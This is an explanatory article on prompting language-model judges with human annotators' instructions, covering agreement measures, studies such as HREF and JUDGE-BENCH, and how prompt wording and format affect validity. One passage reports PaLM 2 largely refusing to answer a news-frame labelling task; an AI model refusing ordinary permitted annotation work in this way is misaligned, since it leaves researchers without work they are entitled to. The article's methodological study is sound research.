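# Using Human Annotation Instructions to Prompt Model Judges: Fidelity, Its Limits and Invalid Responses

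## Human annotation and models used as judges

Human annotation means assigning labels or ratings to texts, images or other material according to shared instructions. Researchers use it to build training data, study language and measure the quality of computer-generated writing. Since about 2023, many have handed part of this work to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which reply to a written request (the prompt). Researchers commonly paste the human annotators' instructions into the prompt, collect the model's answers and measure how well they match the human ones. The resulting score depends on what the annotators knew beyond the written instructions and on how researchers convert the model's free-text answers into ratings.

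### How an annotation study works

A study starts with items, the individual texts to be judged, such as tweets or short stories. Each annotator reads instructions that explain what to judge and what the possible answers mean, then chooses among fixed answer options. Researchers call these instructions guidelines or a codebook when they are long and define categories in detail. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people assessed long texts written by models. Yes/no judgments were the most common format, at 26% of papers, followed closely by choices between two texts and ratings on a numbered scale. Among the papers that gave figures, the median study had three annotators and 170 items. Only about half of the papers included their guidelines, so a researcher who wanted to reuse the others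 would have to request them from the authors.

Several people judge each item because individuals differ, and the researcher then merges their answers, usually by majority vote for categories and often by taking the mean for ratings. Some teams have the annotators talk until they agree. Later researchers treat the merged value as "the human judgment", although it may be a value that no annotator gave. For example, ratings of 2, 4 and 5 average to 3.67, which an annotator can't choose on a whole-number scale.

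Much of what shapes annotators' answers is not in the written instructions. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends that annotators label a small batch and the researcher then check its quality, for instance by measuring how well the annotators agree. If the quality is poor, the researcher retrains the annotators or clarifies the guidelines, and the annotators label another batch. The term "annotation protocol" covers the written instructions as well as the training, the interface, the answer options, the number of annotators and the rules for discarding data.

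Parts of a protocol other than its questions and rating scale can matter a great deal. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) collected ratings of 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The raters scored grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the story's prompt from 1 to 5. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave both kinds of story similar averages when each worker saw only one kind. Three English teachers using the same interface rated the human stories higher, at 4.38 against 3.73 for coherence and 3.82 against 2.54 for relevance. Crowd workers also distinguished the two kinds when they saw them side by side, giving the human stories 3.49 for relevance and GPT-2's 2.70. The questions and scale stayed the same throughout,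 while the raters and the stories they had for comparison changed. Experience probably mattered too, since the teachers reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle their ratings, while most crowd workers rated only one or two.

### Models in the annotator's place

A model judge is a language model that researchers prompt to rate or label texts as a human annotator would. Researchers use model judges largely because they cost less than human annotators. In an early and influential comparison, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*) had ChatGPT label tweets and news articles for less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the Mechanical Turk price. ChatGPT was also more accurate than the crowd workers, by about 25 percentage points on average.

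Cheap labels from a model judge are useful only if they can stand in for human labels, and the judge's consistency is no evidence that they can. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges, several of them released in 2026. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost the same verdicts each time it compared the same pairs of answers, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect repetition. It also had the strongest position bias of the group. Across trials that showed each pair in both orders, it chose the answer in a given position at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of a judge unaffected by order. Asking such a model three times and taking a majority vote would remove very little of that error, because the model repeats it each time.

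Researchers therefore routinely check model judges against human annotators. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested models on the JUDGE-BENCH collection of datasets and recommended this check for every new task. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models uphold the norms of research integrity, three people labelled 1,000 model responses with the same decision rubric that the model judges received. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the majority human label on 90.8% of the 997 valid cases. How good this result is depends on how much agreement would be expected by chance.

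### Measuring agreement

Suppose the human majority marks 20 of 100 online comments as toxic and 80 as harmless. Judge A also marks 20 as toxic, but only 10 of them are the same comments. It therefore agrees with the human majority on 10 toxic and 70 harmless comments, or 80% of the total. Judge B also reaches 80% agreement by answering "harmless" every time, whatever the comment says.

Cohen's kappa separates these two cases by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

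κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each set of labels kept its own proportions but assigned its labels to items at random. It equals the product of the two sets' shares for each label, summed over all labels. For judge A that is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. For judge B it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance. For GPT-5.5 in the research-integrity test, kappa was 0.857, so chance explains little of its 90.8% agreement.

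Correcting for chance lowers agreement less when the labels are evenly spread. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 94.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.879, close to what the formula gives for a chance agreement of one half. On MT-Bench, where people could also declare a tie, the same model scored 84.8%, with a kappa of only 0.489. Chance correction accounts for only part of this drop, although Norman and colleagues attribute the drop to it as well. With three labels and their chance agreement of one third, 84.8% would give a kappa of about 0.77. The most likely explanation for the rest of the gap is that the kappa includes the items people called ties, which the percentage leaves out. If so, the two figures cover different items and are not comparable.

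This basic form of kappa suits categories. On a five-point scale, it counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 against a 5. For ratings, researchers therefore often use the Spearman correlation, which replaces each score with its rank among that rater's scores and measures how closely the two rankings match, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). It ignores how harsh a rater is. If people give four stories 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a model gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the Spearman correlation is 1, although the two never agree on a rating. Kendall's tau, a related measure, is the share of pairs of items that both raters put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

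Krippendorff's alpha is the usual choice for more than two annotators. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In one of the paper's examples, two observers give ten items a 0 or a 1 and match on six of them, yet alpha is only 0.095, because zeros are so common that chance alone would produce nearly as many matches. Alpha can also be computed when some answers are missing, and it can count a small difference between answers as less disagreement than a large one. In another example, with four observers, twelve items and 7 of the 48 answers missing, the same data give an alpha of 0.743 if the numbers are names for categories and 0.849 if they are points on an evenly spaced scale, so readers need to know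 which kind of scale was assumed to interpret an alpha.

Model judges can agree with one another more than human annotators do and still correlate only weakly with the human scores. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three model judges with three human annotators on analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. For comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the humans, but each judge's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges share a pattern of their own. That is plausible, but an alpha of 0.09 also means that the human average was unreliable, so no judge could have correlated with it very strongly.

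### The first verbatim copies

The idea of giving a model the same protocol as human annotators dates from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. Chiang and Lee (2023) submitted *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* in January 2023 and knew of no earlier attempt, though Gilardi and colleagues' work appeared while their paper was under review. They used Karpinska and colleagues' story-rating task, which has four attributes and a five-point scale, and hired three certified English teachers through a freelance platform. Each teacher rated 200 human-written stories and 200 GPT-2 stories. Four language models received the same instructions, stories and questions. Three of the models answered every question three times to imitate three annotators, while ChatGPT answered only once because its queries were limited at the time.

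The average ratings show which models could distinguish human-written stories from GPT-2 stories. Each cell gives the mean ratings for the two kinds of story in that order.

| Attribute | Teachers | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | text-curie-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 3.76 / 3.56 | 4.22 / 4.07 | 3.83 / 2.98 | 3.19 / 3.23 |
| Cohesiveness | 4.29 / 3.19 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 3.55 / 2.48 | 2.82 / 2.82 |
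| Likability | 3.78 / 2.59 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 2.44 / 1.59 | 2.85 / 2.86 |
| Relevance | 3.35 / 2.38 | 4.40 / 4.02 | 3.29 / 2.02 | 3.06 / 3.01 |

The weaker OpenAI model, text-curie-001, gave human-written and machine-written stories nearly the same ratings, and T0 mostly did too. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, then OpenAI's strongest models, rated the human stories higher on every attribute, as the teachers did. Chiang and Lee concluded from this that a model could produce results consistent with those of experts. However, text-davinci-003 favored the human stories by a much smaller margin than the teachers did. It rated them 0.15 points higher in likability, while the teachers rated them 1.19 points higher.

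A model can also get two group averages in the right order while disagreeing with the teachers about most individual stories. To test for this, Chiang and Lee averaged the three teachers' ratings of each story, did the same with text-davinci-003's three answers, and computed Kendall's tau between the two lists of averages. They chose a correlation to see whether the model rates a story higher when the teachers do, whatever the exact number. They also computed the average tau between pairs of teachers. Here too, the first figure is for human-written stories and the second for GPT-2's.

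| Attribute | Model and teachers' average | One teacher and another |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.15 |
| Cohesiveness | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.18 |
| Likability | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.09 / 0.12 |
| Relevance | 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.38 / 0.41 |

All the correlations between the model and the teachers were statistically significant, but most were small. If no stories had tied, a tau of 0.12 would mean that the model and the teachers put 56% of story pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance; a tau of 0.43 would mean about 72%. The teachers did not agree much with one another either, which makes the model look respectable. However, the two columns are not quite comparable, because the model-teacher correlations used averages of three ratings on both sides, while the teacher-teacher correlations used single ratings. Averaging smooths out individual quirks and tends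 to raise a correlation.

These numbers describe models from late 2022 and early 2023, and judges of 2026 do far better on many tasks, as the research-integrity test shows. The procedure has lasted, including one departure from it that Chiang and Lee pointed out themselves. The teachers clicked one of five options on an online form, while the models replied in free text. A parser, a short set of rules, deleted phrases such as "out of 5" and took the first number left in the reply. Such a form accepts only permitted ratings, but a free-text reply can be an invalid response, one from which no permitted judgment can be extracted.

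### Two reasons to copy

A verbatim prompt reproduces the human instructions word for word, apart from any added sentence on the form of the answer. One reason to use such a prompt is that it may produce better judgments. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, argue this for specialist work such as marking disease names in medical abstracts, where even experts disagree about borderline cases and about where a name begins and ends. The guidelines record how a project settled those questions, so a model prompted with them should come closer to the project's labels. An experiment with and without the guidelines can test this prediction.

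The other reason for giving models the human annotators' instructions is fairness. Chiang and Lee gave teachers and models the same instructions, samples and questions in order to make "a fair and meaningful comparison". If the two groups had answered different questions, those differences might have explained a gap between their ratings. Better labels would be welcome but are not the aim, so a verbatim prompt could make the comparison fair even if it produced poor labels.

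The grammar question in their study shows how the two aims can conflict. The instructions did not specify whether punctuation counts as grammar. ChatGPT marked stories down for punctuation errors, and most of the teachers also checked punctuation, but one objected that it is not grammar. If a researcher added a sentence telling the model to count punctuation, its agreement with the teachers' average might well rise. But the model would then have guidance that no teacher had, so the higher score would no longer show how people and a model respond to the same instructions.

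## Turning a human protocol into a prompt

Annotators learn a task from written instructions, the screen they click on and often a practice round or a talk with the researcher. A model judge usually has only the prompt. To convert a protocol, a researcher finds the original instructions, removes or replaces references to the interface, inserts the item, lists the permitted answers and adds a format instruction, which specifies the form of the answer.

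*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes both the full guideline given to annotators and the prompts made from it, so it can serve as a worked example. HREF is a benchmark of how well models carry out users' requests. To pick a judge for it, the team collected four judgments from hired annotators on each of 1,752 pairs of model responses and measured how often each candidate judge agreed with them. They based the prompt on the guideline in order "to maximize the fairness in comparison".

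### Finding the original instructions

The papers Mei and colleagues examined often omit important parts of their human evaluation protocols and scatter the details they do give. These details appear in both the main text and the appendix in 47% of the papers, only in the main text in 33%, and only in the appendix in 20%. Some papers omit even basic figures, with 15% leaving out the number of items and 23% the number of annotators.

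Papers left out details of their human annotation before model judges existed. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), an audit of machine-learning papers in social computing, found that only a slim majority of those with their own human labels specified the number of annotators in some way. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) covers language-processing research from 2018 to 2025 and still found no consistent standards for documenting who the annotators are, how they work or how researchers control quality. It recommends substantially more detail in studies that evaluate models, where a model judge would most often replace human annotators.

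The instructions a researcher finds may be only a summary of what the annotators read. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared six models with human annotators on ten datasets, using prompts that followed, where applicable, the guidelines "outlined in the papers describing the dataset". Such an outline can leave out examples and borderline cases that the annotators saw, in which case even a prompt that copies every published word is incomplete.

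HREF doesn't have this problem, because the same team wrote the guideline and the prompt. They adapted the guideline from AlpacaEval, an earlier benchmark, by editing its checklist, adding two worked examples and allowing ties.

Instructions can also be copied from a model judge to human annotators. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark on writing legal briefs, gave legal experts the same instructions as its model judge. This guarantees matching wording, but the experts then work from a text designed for a model. Raters also graded the fairness of the resulting scores from 1 to 5. For summaries of legal arguments, the judge's scores received an average fairness grade of 4.6, while the averages for individual human assessors ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. The judge may have been better at the task, but it also had the advantage of instructions written for it.

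### Removing the interface

The HREF guideline opens with a welcome, an introduction to the researchers and a statement that they want to learn "what kinds of responses from chatbots you prefer". Annotators should expect to spend five to ten minutes on longer items and less than a minute on shorter ones. They should not rush, because they are paid for their time and not per judgment.

None of this is in the prompt, which begins with a single line telling the model it is a helpful assistant that rates responses. Most of the cuts make sense, since a model has no wage to protect. But the passage on time also told annotators how carefully to read, and the prompt gives the model no such instruction. The annotators spent about 180 seconds on each judgment, so they seem to have taken their time.

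The core of the guideline is a list of five questions: whether a response follows the request precisely, whether it is helpful, whether its language is natural, whether it is accurate, and which of the two responses the reader prefers aesthetically. The prompt includes all five word for word, along with the short example after each one.

Instructions copied word for word can still change meaning. The guideline that Lyu and colleagues published in 2024 gives, as an example of an inaccurate response, one claiming that Donald Trump is the current US president. The example was correct then but has been wrong since January 2025, so a researcher who reuses the text unchanged today instructs the judge to mark a true statement as false. The change is subtler in the aesthetic question, where an annotator told to answer "based on your aesthetics" gives a personal opinion, but a model's answer reflects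 whatever preferences its training produced.

### Inserting the item

The annotators saw each request and its two responses on a website. The prompt has labelled blanks for the same three texts, which a program fills in for each item. Lyu and colleagues shuffled the order of the two responses for both the annotators and the models, which prevented a habit of choosing the left-hand or first response from biasing the comparison.

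They also carried over the two worked examples, with small corrections. The guideline labels the responses A and B, but its explanations use "1" or "2" for the one annotators should select. The prompt uses A and B throughout. In another change, each example in the prompt has a short explanation between the two responses and the question of which is best. The item to be judged has no such explanation, so the model must answer without the reasoning that precedes the answer in both examples.

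A model normally receives each item in a fresh prompt, without seeing the others. A human annotator who reaches the tenth pair remembers the previous nine and may have become stricter or more lenient because of them. This difference matters most for rating scales, where people need some experience to decide what deserves a 5. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' story study needed 10 to 20 stories to settle their ratings.

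Worked examples can make up for some of this lost experience, but they don't reliably help. Calderon and colleagues added four items to the prompt, each with the label that most annotators had chosen. On a collection of rated news summaries, this raised GPT-4o-mini's correlation with the human ratings from 0.49 to 0.60. On a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.65 to 0.55. The examples also give the model some of the annotators' own answers, which is fine if the aim is better labels but makes the comparison less even.

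### Listing the answers and fixing their form

HREF's annotators could choose A, B or a tie, and 4.9% of their judgments were ties. The written guideline doesn't mention ties, so the option was presumably part of the website. With only that text, the judge would have had two permitted answers and could never have matched a human tie. Lyu and colleagues therefore had to depart from the text to give the judge the same choices as the annotators. They added a tie option to the prompt and explained that it applies when the responses are "similarly good or bad".

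The prompt then tells the model to answer with only A, B or "tie", and repeats the three options just before the real item. The human annotators didn't need this format instruction because they had buttons.

Sliders are harder to replace. In one of the translation datasets described below, annotators rated each translation by moving a slider between 0 and 100, and the software recorded the number. A model has to write the number itself. The range of answers is the same, but dragging a slider to roughly three quarters is not quite the same choice as writing "75".

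### What has no place in the prompt

Much of HREF's protocol concerned who could take part. Lyu and colleagues recruited native English speakers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. All had at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99% for earlier work. Fifty of them took a qualification test of ten response pairs, each with one clearly better response, and needed at least nine right to pass. The team kept 16 people and paid them $16 an hour.

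The prompt contains nothing that corresponds to this selection. A researcher could give candidate models the same ten pairs and reject the models that fail, but the models would not get the practice that people got from taking the test. Many researchers also include attention checks, which are items with an obvious answer that expose careless annotators, and discard the work of anyone who fails. If they keep every answer from the model, they are comparing unfiltered model judgments with filtered human ones.

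Training leaves an even larger gap. Kim and colleagues describe how newcomers to a project may practice on documents that already have reference answers. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) points out that people internalize the feedback from their training, while a model needs it in writing. A copy of the guidelines won't include these lessons unless someone adds them.

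An annotator who is unsure whether punctuation counts as grammar can also ask the researcher, who may share the answer with the whole team. A model that must reply with a single rating can't ask, so it has to decide by itself, possibly differently from one item to the next.

### JUDGE-BENCH

Bavaresco and colleagues did this conversion on a much larger scale, testing 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, which covers 20 datasets with over 70,000 items. Some items are human language, such as sentences from linguistics publications and telephone conversations. Others are model outputs, including recipes, news summaries, translations and solutions to mathematics problems. Experts annotated some datasets, and crowd workers annotated others.

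The team put every dataset into a common file format containing the items, the human judgments and a prompt for each property that people had judged. They used the original human instructions as the prompt where these were available, and added a format instruction: "Answer with one of {}. Do not explain your answer." The braces stand for the permitted answers. In the telephone task, for example, people rated from 1 to 5 "how plausible is it that the last response belongs to the dialogue". The model's prompt would contain that question, the conversation and a request to answer with one of the five numbers.

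Bavaresco and colleagues also limited replies to 25 new tokens (words or parts of words) for open models, whose files anyone can download, and to 5 for proprietary models. Five tokens are enough for "4" or "Unsafe", but a reply that starts with "I would rate this response" would probably be cut off before the rating. The annotators had no comparable limit, and the format instruction doesn't mention the models' limit.

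Each model always generated the most likely next token, so it gave one nearly fixed answer per item. The human label often combined several people's answers. Three annotators were typical, but the chatbot-safety dataset DICES had about 70 for one part and 120 for another.

The table shows the average scores of the six models that gave a usable answer at least 98% of the time. The team filled in the missing answers at random, so a small part of each score comes from chance.

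| Model | Category labels (Cohen's kappa) | Ratings (Spearman correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Command R+ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

These scores are now of historical interest because the models date from 2024 and far stronger ones have replaced them. The wide variation in a single model's results under one procedure is still useful to know. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.84 when it judged which of two outputs followed an instruction, but −0.24, which is worse than chance, on one part of DICES. For ratings, its correlations ranged from 0.17 on one set of translations from Chinese to 0.82 on solutions to school mathematics problems. On most datasets with several annotators, the models scored well below the human upper bound, which is the average agreement of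 single annotators with the combined human judgment.

An average over such different tasks depends heavily on how researchers weight them. Each dataset, or each part of a divided one, counts equally here, so the 52 recipes influence the average correlation as much as 19,974 translations from Chinese. ROSCOE, a collection of model-written reasoning, has only 756 items but supplies four of the 15 correlations behind each average because it is divided into four parts.

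### How closely JUDGE-BENCH followed the originals

Bavaresco and colleagues write that most datasets include the original instructions, but in their overview of the collection they mark guidelines as available for ten datasets and unavailable for the other ten. The ten they mark as lacking guidelines are two sets of grammaticality judgments, DICES, a set of toxic requests to chatbots, two sets of chatbot conversations and four sets of translations from WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation.

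The imbalance is much greater when counted by items. The sizes in the overview add up to 71,530 items, of which 63,129 (88%) are in the ten datasets without guidelines. Translations alone make up three quarters of the collection. For most items, therefore, the team had no original guideline to copy in full.

The two statements may still be compatible. A dataset's publication can quote the question that annotators answered without including their full guidelines, and the team may have counted such a question as the original instruction. The diagram on the paper's first page suggests something similar. It shows an instruction to rate WMT translations from 0 to 100, with scores from a human expert and from models below it, although the overview marks that dataset with a cross. The instruction could be the experts' own text or the team's reconstruction of it.

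For datasets with no instructions, the team wrote a prompt from the original publication, using its task description and its definitions of what annotators rated. The other prompts may not be exact copies either, since the description of the file format calls them instructions "similar to those originally given to the human annotators". According to the documentation in parea-ai's *JUDGE-BENCH*, a public copy of the project's software, a script sends each model the prompt stored with the dataset and can add a request for a short answer. This matches the paper's account, but the documentation doesn't identify which prompts were copied and which were reconstructed. Finding out requires comparing each stored prompt with the original study's materials.

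This uncertainty matters because scores differ sharply between datasets with a tick for guidelines and those with a cross. The next table shows the two leading models' published results for each group.

| Model and measure | Guidelines available | Guidelines unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, kappa | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, kappa | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, Spearman correlation | 0.61 | 0.34 |
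| Llama 3.1 70B, Spearman correlation | 0.57 | 0.22 |

The original wording may not explain this gap, because the tasks differ too. The half without guidelines includes DICES, where people disagreed a great deal about safety, and all the translation datasets, which require knowledge of two languages. Either half might have produced similar scores with the other kind of prompt. The team's experiments with reworded prompts don't settle the question, because all three datasets they used are marked as having no guidelines. The prompts they call "original" in those experiments may therefore be their own wording.

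The same confusion affects one of the paper's main findings. On rating tasks, every model correlated better with non-expert annotators than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, and they call this speculative. But all three rating datasets they list as non-expert have guidelines, while only one of the seven they list as expert does. The models may have matched experts less well partly because their prompts contained less of what the experts had read.

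### Three degrees of fidelity

The word "same" in "the same instructions" can refer to three degrees of fidelity:

- **Same words:** the prompt reproduces the written instructions, apart from the format instruction.
- **Same information:** the model has everything the annotators knew about the task that could affect their answers, and nothing relevant that they lacked.
- **Same conditions of work:** the model also judges in similar circumstances, including the answer options, the other items in view, the time for thought and the chance to ask questions.

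A prompt can repeat the annotators' written instructions word for word and still contain less information than they had. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* reports an example from its own labelling of research papers. The instruction was to enter the number of human annotators, or to leave the field blank if a paper didn't give one. But some papers gave the total number of people on the project, others gave the number per item, and a few gave both. The labellers' answers diverged, so the team converted them into a simpler label for whether a paper gave any such information. A model given the original instruction would face the same ambiguity, while the final human labels reflect the later decision. The model could then follow the instruction correctly and still disagree with those labels.

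Comparing a judge with human annotators is also unfair if the judge has extra information. In a second version of the HREF prompt, Lyu and colleagues added a human-written answer to the same request, which the annotators never saw. In three of the five questions, they also added a sentence telling the judge to compare the responses with this answer. They measured agreement by leaving out one of the four annotators at a time and checking how often the judge matched the most common choice of the other three. Llama 3.1 70B matched it 66.2% of the time without the human-written answer and 67.9% with it. The annotators, tested in the same way, scored 67.0%. The judge therefore exceeded the annotators' rate only when it had information they lacked. That is a good reason to use the second prompt for scoring models, but it doesn't show that the judge would outperform people with the same information.

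A prompt can use different words and still give the model the information annotators had. Replacing the outdated example about the president would bring the prompt closer to what annotators understood in 2024. Adding the tie option, which annotators knew from the website, also brought it closer. Some of JUDGE-BENCH's reconstructed prompts may contain everything that mattered in the lost originals, but nobody can confirm this without finding them.

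Human annotators and a model can have the same information but work under different conditions. Karpinska and colleagues' crowd workers had the same questions and scale throughout, yet their ratings changed when they saw human and machine stories side by side. A researcher can reproduce some conditions for a model, for example by presenting several items in one conversation or by collecting three separate answers. Others, such as pay, have no obvious equivalent. A researcher who wants to know whether people and models judge differently needs to match any condition that could change the answer. There is no reason to do this if the goal is only to get accurate labels.

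JUDGE-BENCH's format instruction includes the sentence "Do not explain your answer." A person can follow it and still think before answering, but models in 2024 did most of their step-by-step reasoning in their output, so a short reply without an explanation left them little room to reason. Bavaresco and colleagues also tried a version that asked for reasoning first and allowed 1,000 tokens, but it didn't consistently improve agreement.

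## Original wording compared with shorter, longer and reworded prompts

If the wording of the annotators' instructions helps a model judge, then describing the same task in other words should lower the judge's agreement with the annotators. The cleanest test would change only the words and keep the items, the permitted answers and the information in the prompt fixed. Most experiments also add or remove definitions, worked examples or room for reasoning, so their prompts differ in content as well as wording.

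### The human text and its rivals

HREF provides the most direct evidence for using the human text. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge prompt based on their annotators' guideline with three alternatives: one with different worked examples, one with no examples and one with entirely different text. All three produced judgments that agreed less with the annotators'. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the criteria the original prompt shared with the annotators, which is plausible because the annotators could see the guideline when they chose their answers. But the prompt without examples also left out information the annotators had seen, so the result supports giving a model the same information more strongly than it supports using the same wording.

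An earlier test in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) was less favorable. It started with a short prompt for rating news summaries, then added the definitions and step-by-step instructions that human raters had received for SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. ChatGPT's correlations with the human scores changed a good deal, especially when the comparison used each summarization system's average score, but they rose only modestly, and only in a few cases where the prompt added the definitions without the steps.

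Bavaresco and colleagues tried other prompts on three JUDGE-BENCH datasets that were hard for models: the experts' safety labels from DICES and two sets of translation ratings from WMT 2023. Besides rewording the prompts, they added labelled examples (six for DICES, four for each translation dataset) or asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The table shows Cohen's kappa for DICES and Spearman correlations for the translations.

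| Dataset and prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, original | 0.01 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| DICES, reworded | −0.13 | −0.36 | −0.09 |
| DICES, with examples | 0.01 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| DICES, step by step | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.02 |
| English–German, original | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| English–German, reworded | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| English–German, with examples | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
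| English–German, step by step | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Chinese–English, original | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Chinese–English, reworded | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Chinese–English, with examples | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Chinese–English, step by step | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Rewording lowered agreement in seven of the nine comparisons. The biggest drop was on DICES, where Llama 3.1 70B's kappa fell from −0.13 to −0.36 with a new prompt that explained safety at greater length. Models already tended to answer "Unsafe" or "Unsure" rather than "Safe" on this dataset, and the longer explanation may have strengthened that tendency. Agreement also mostly fell on the translations, where the new prompts described a good translation more briefly.

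The reworded prompts' seven losses out of nine would favor the human wording, but the team may have written the "original" prompts for these datasets itself. Results also varied a lot among the reworded prompts. On English–German translations, Llama 3.1 70B's correlation averaged 0.08 across several paraphrases, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Given that spread, at least one paraphrase probably beat the original's 0.14, and a team that tried only that one would have concluded that rewording helps.

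Examples helped the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, most, raising its correlation from 0.08 to 0.19 on one translation dataset and from 0.02 to 0.15 on the other. The two larger models gained at most 0.06. On DICES, examples raised Mixtral from slightly below chance to chance and made Llama 3.1 70B worse. Calderon and colleagues also got mixed results with examples.

### Definitions and length

Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, varied four features of a prompt: whether it defined the labels, whether its text was standard or concise, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it asked for a label or numerical probabilities. This factorial design of 16 prompts covers every combination, so researchers can estimate the effect of each feature by averaging over the other three.

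The four tasks were marking comments as toxic, rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, identifying how a tweet responds to a rumor, and assigning headlines about gun violence to one of nine frames, such as mental health or gun rights. The sentiment task had only eight prompts because no human definitions were available. ChatGPT, PaLM 2 and Falcon 7B, all available by June 2023, produced 362,928 annotations in total.

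The study measured accuracy and compliance, which is another name for the valid response rate. A reply that should contain a label was compliant if string matching found exactly one permitted label in it. A numerical reply also had to follow the rules for probabilities, such as adding up to 1. Accuracy was the share of labels in compliant replies that matched the human labels.

ChatGPT's compliance was at least 88% for every version of every feature, so its accuracy figures are fairly comparable. The next table shows its accuracy in percent before and after each change.

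| Change to the prompt | Toxicity | Sentiment | Rumor stance | News frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the human definitions | 69.5 → 73.1 | not tested | 61.8 → 61.5 | 53.2 → 67.8 |
| Make the text concise | 73.4 → 69.2 | 39.5 → 43.0 | 63.4 → 60.0 | 63.6 → 58.1 |
| Ask for an explanation | 71.3 → 71.2 | 46.1 → 36.2 | 59.6 → 63.7 | 67.0 → 54.9 |
| Ask for probabilities | 74.0 → 68.6 | 46.4 → 35.9 | 69.9 → 53.4 | 67.5 → 53.3 |

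The toxicity and rumor scores are weaker than they look. People labelled 83% of the comments as not toxic, and 84% of the replies to rumors as plain comments. A judge that always gave the most common label would beat every ChatGPT score in those two columns. A gain of a few points may therefore mean only that the model chose that label more often.

Atreja and colleagues took the definitions from the instructions for the original human raters, which makes them the part of this experiment closest to a verbatim prompt. The definitions helped ChatGPT most with news frames, where a name such as "society and culture" doesn't make clear which headlines belong. The macro F1 score, which weights every label equally, however rare, rose from 0.47 to 0.62, so the improvement wasn't limited to common frames.

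The same definitions reduced the other two models' compliance on news frames. Falcon's fell from 65% to 38%, and PaLM 2's from 40% to under 1%, largely because PaLM 2 refused to answer. PaLM 2's accuracy appeared to rise from 62% to 76%, but the second figure is based on fewer than 80 usable replies to about 10,400 requests.

GPT-3 wrote the concise prompts, which had about half as many words as the standard ones. For all three models, they improved accuracy on sentiment and reduced it on toxicity. Atreja and colleagues checked that each concise prompt kept all the information in the standard version, but at least one did not. A concise rumor prompt that should have included definitions tells the model to choose the label that "aligns with the instructions" but doesn't define any of the labels. Part of the measured effect of brevity on that task therefore comes from missing content.

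Longer guidelines may also help strong models and hurt weak ones. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) asked models to mark answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect against reference answers, a task on which people agreed almost perfectly. The team tested two bare prompts of 45 and 58 tokens, one of 245 tokens with guidelines, and one of 301 tokens that added examples. They used Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, to measure the models' agreement with people. Agreement rose slightly with prompt length for the three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, and fell for the others.

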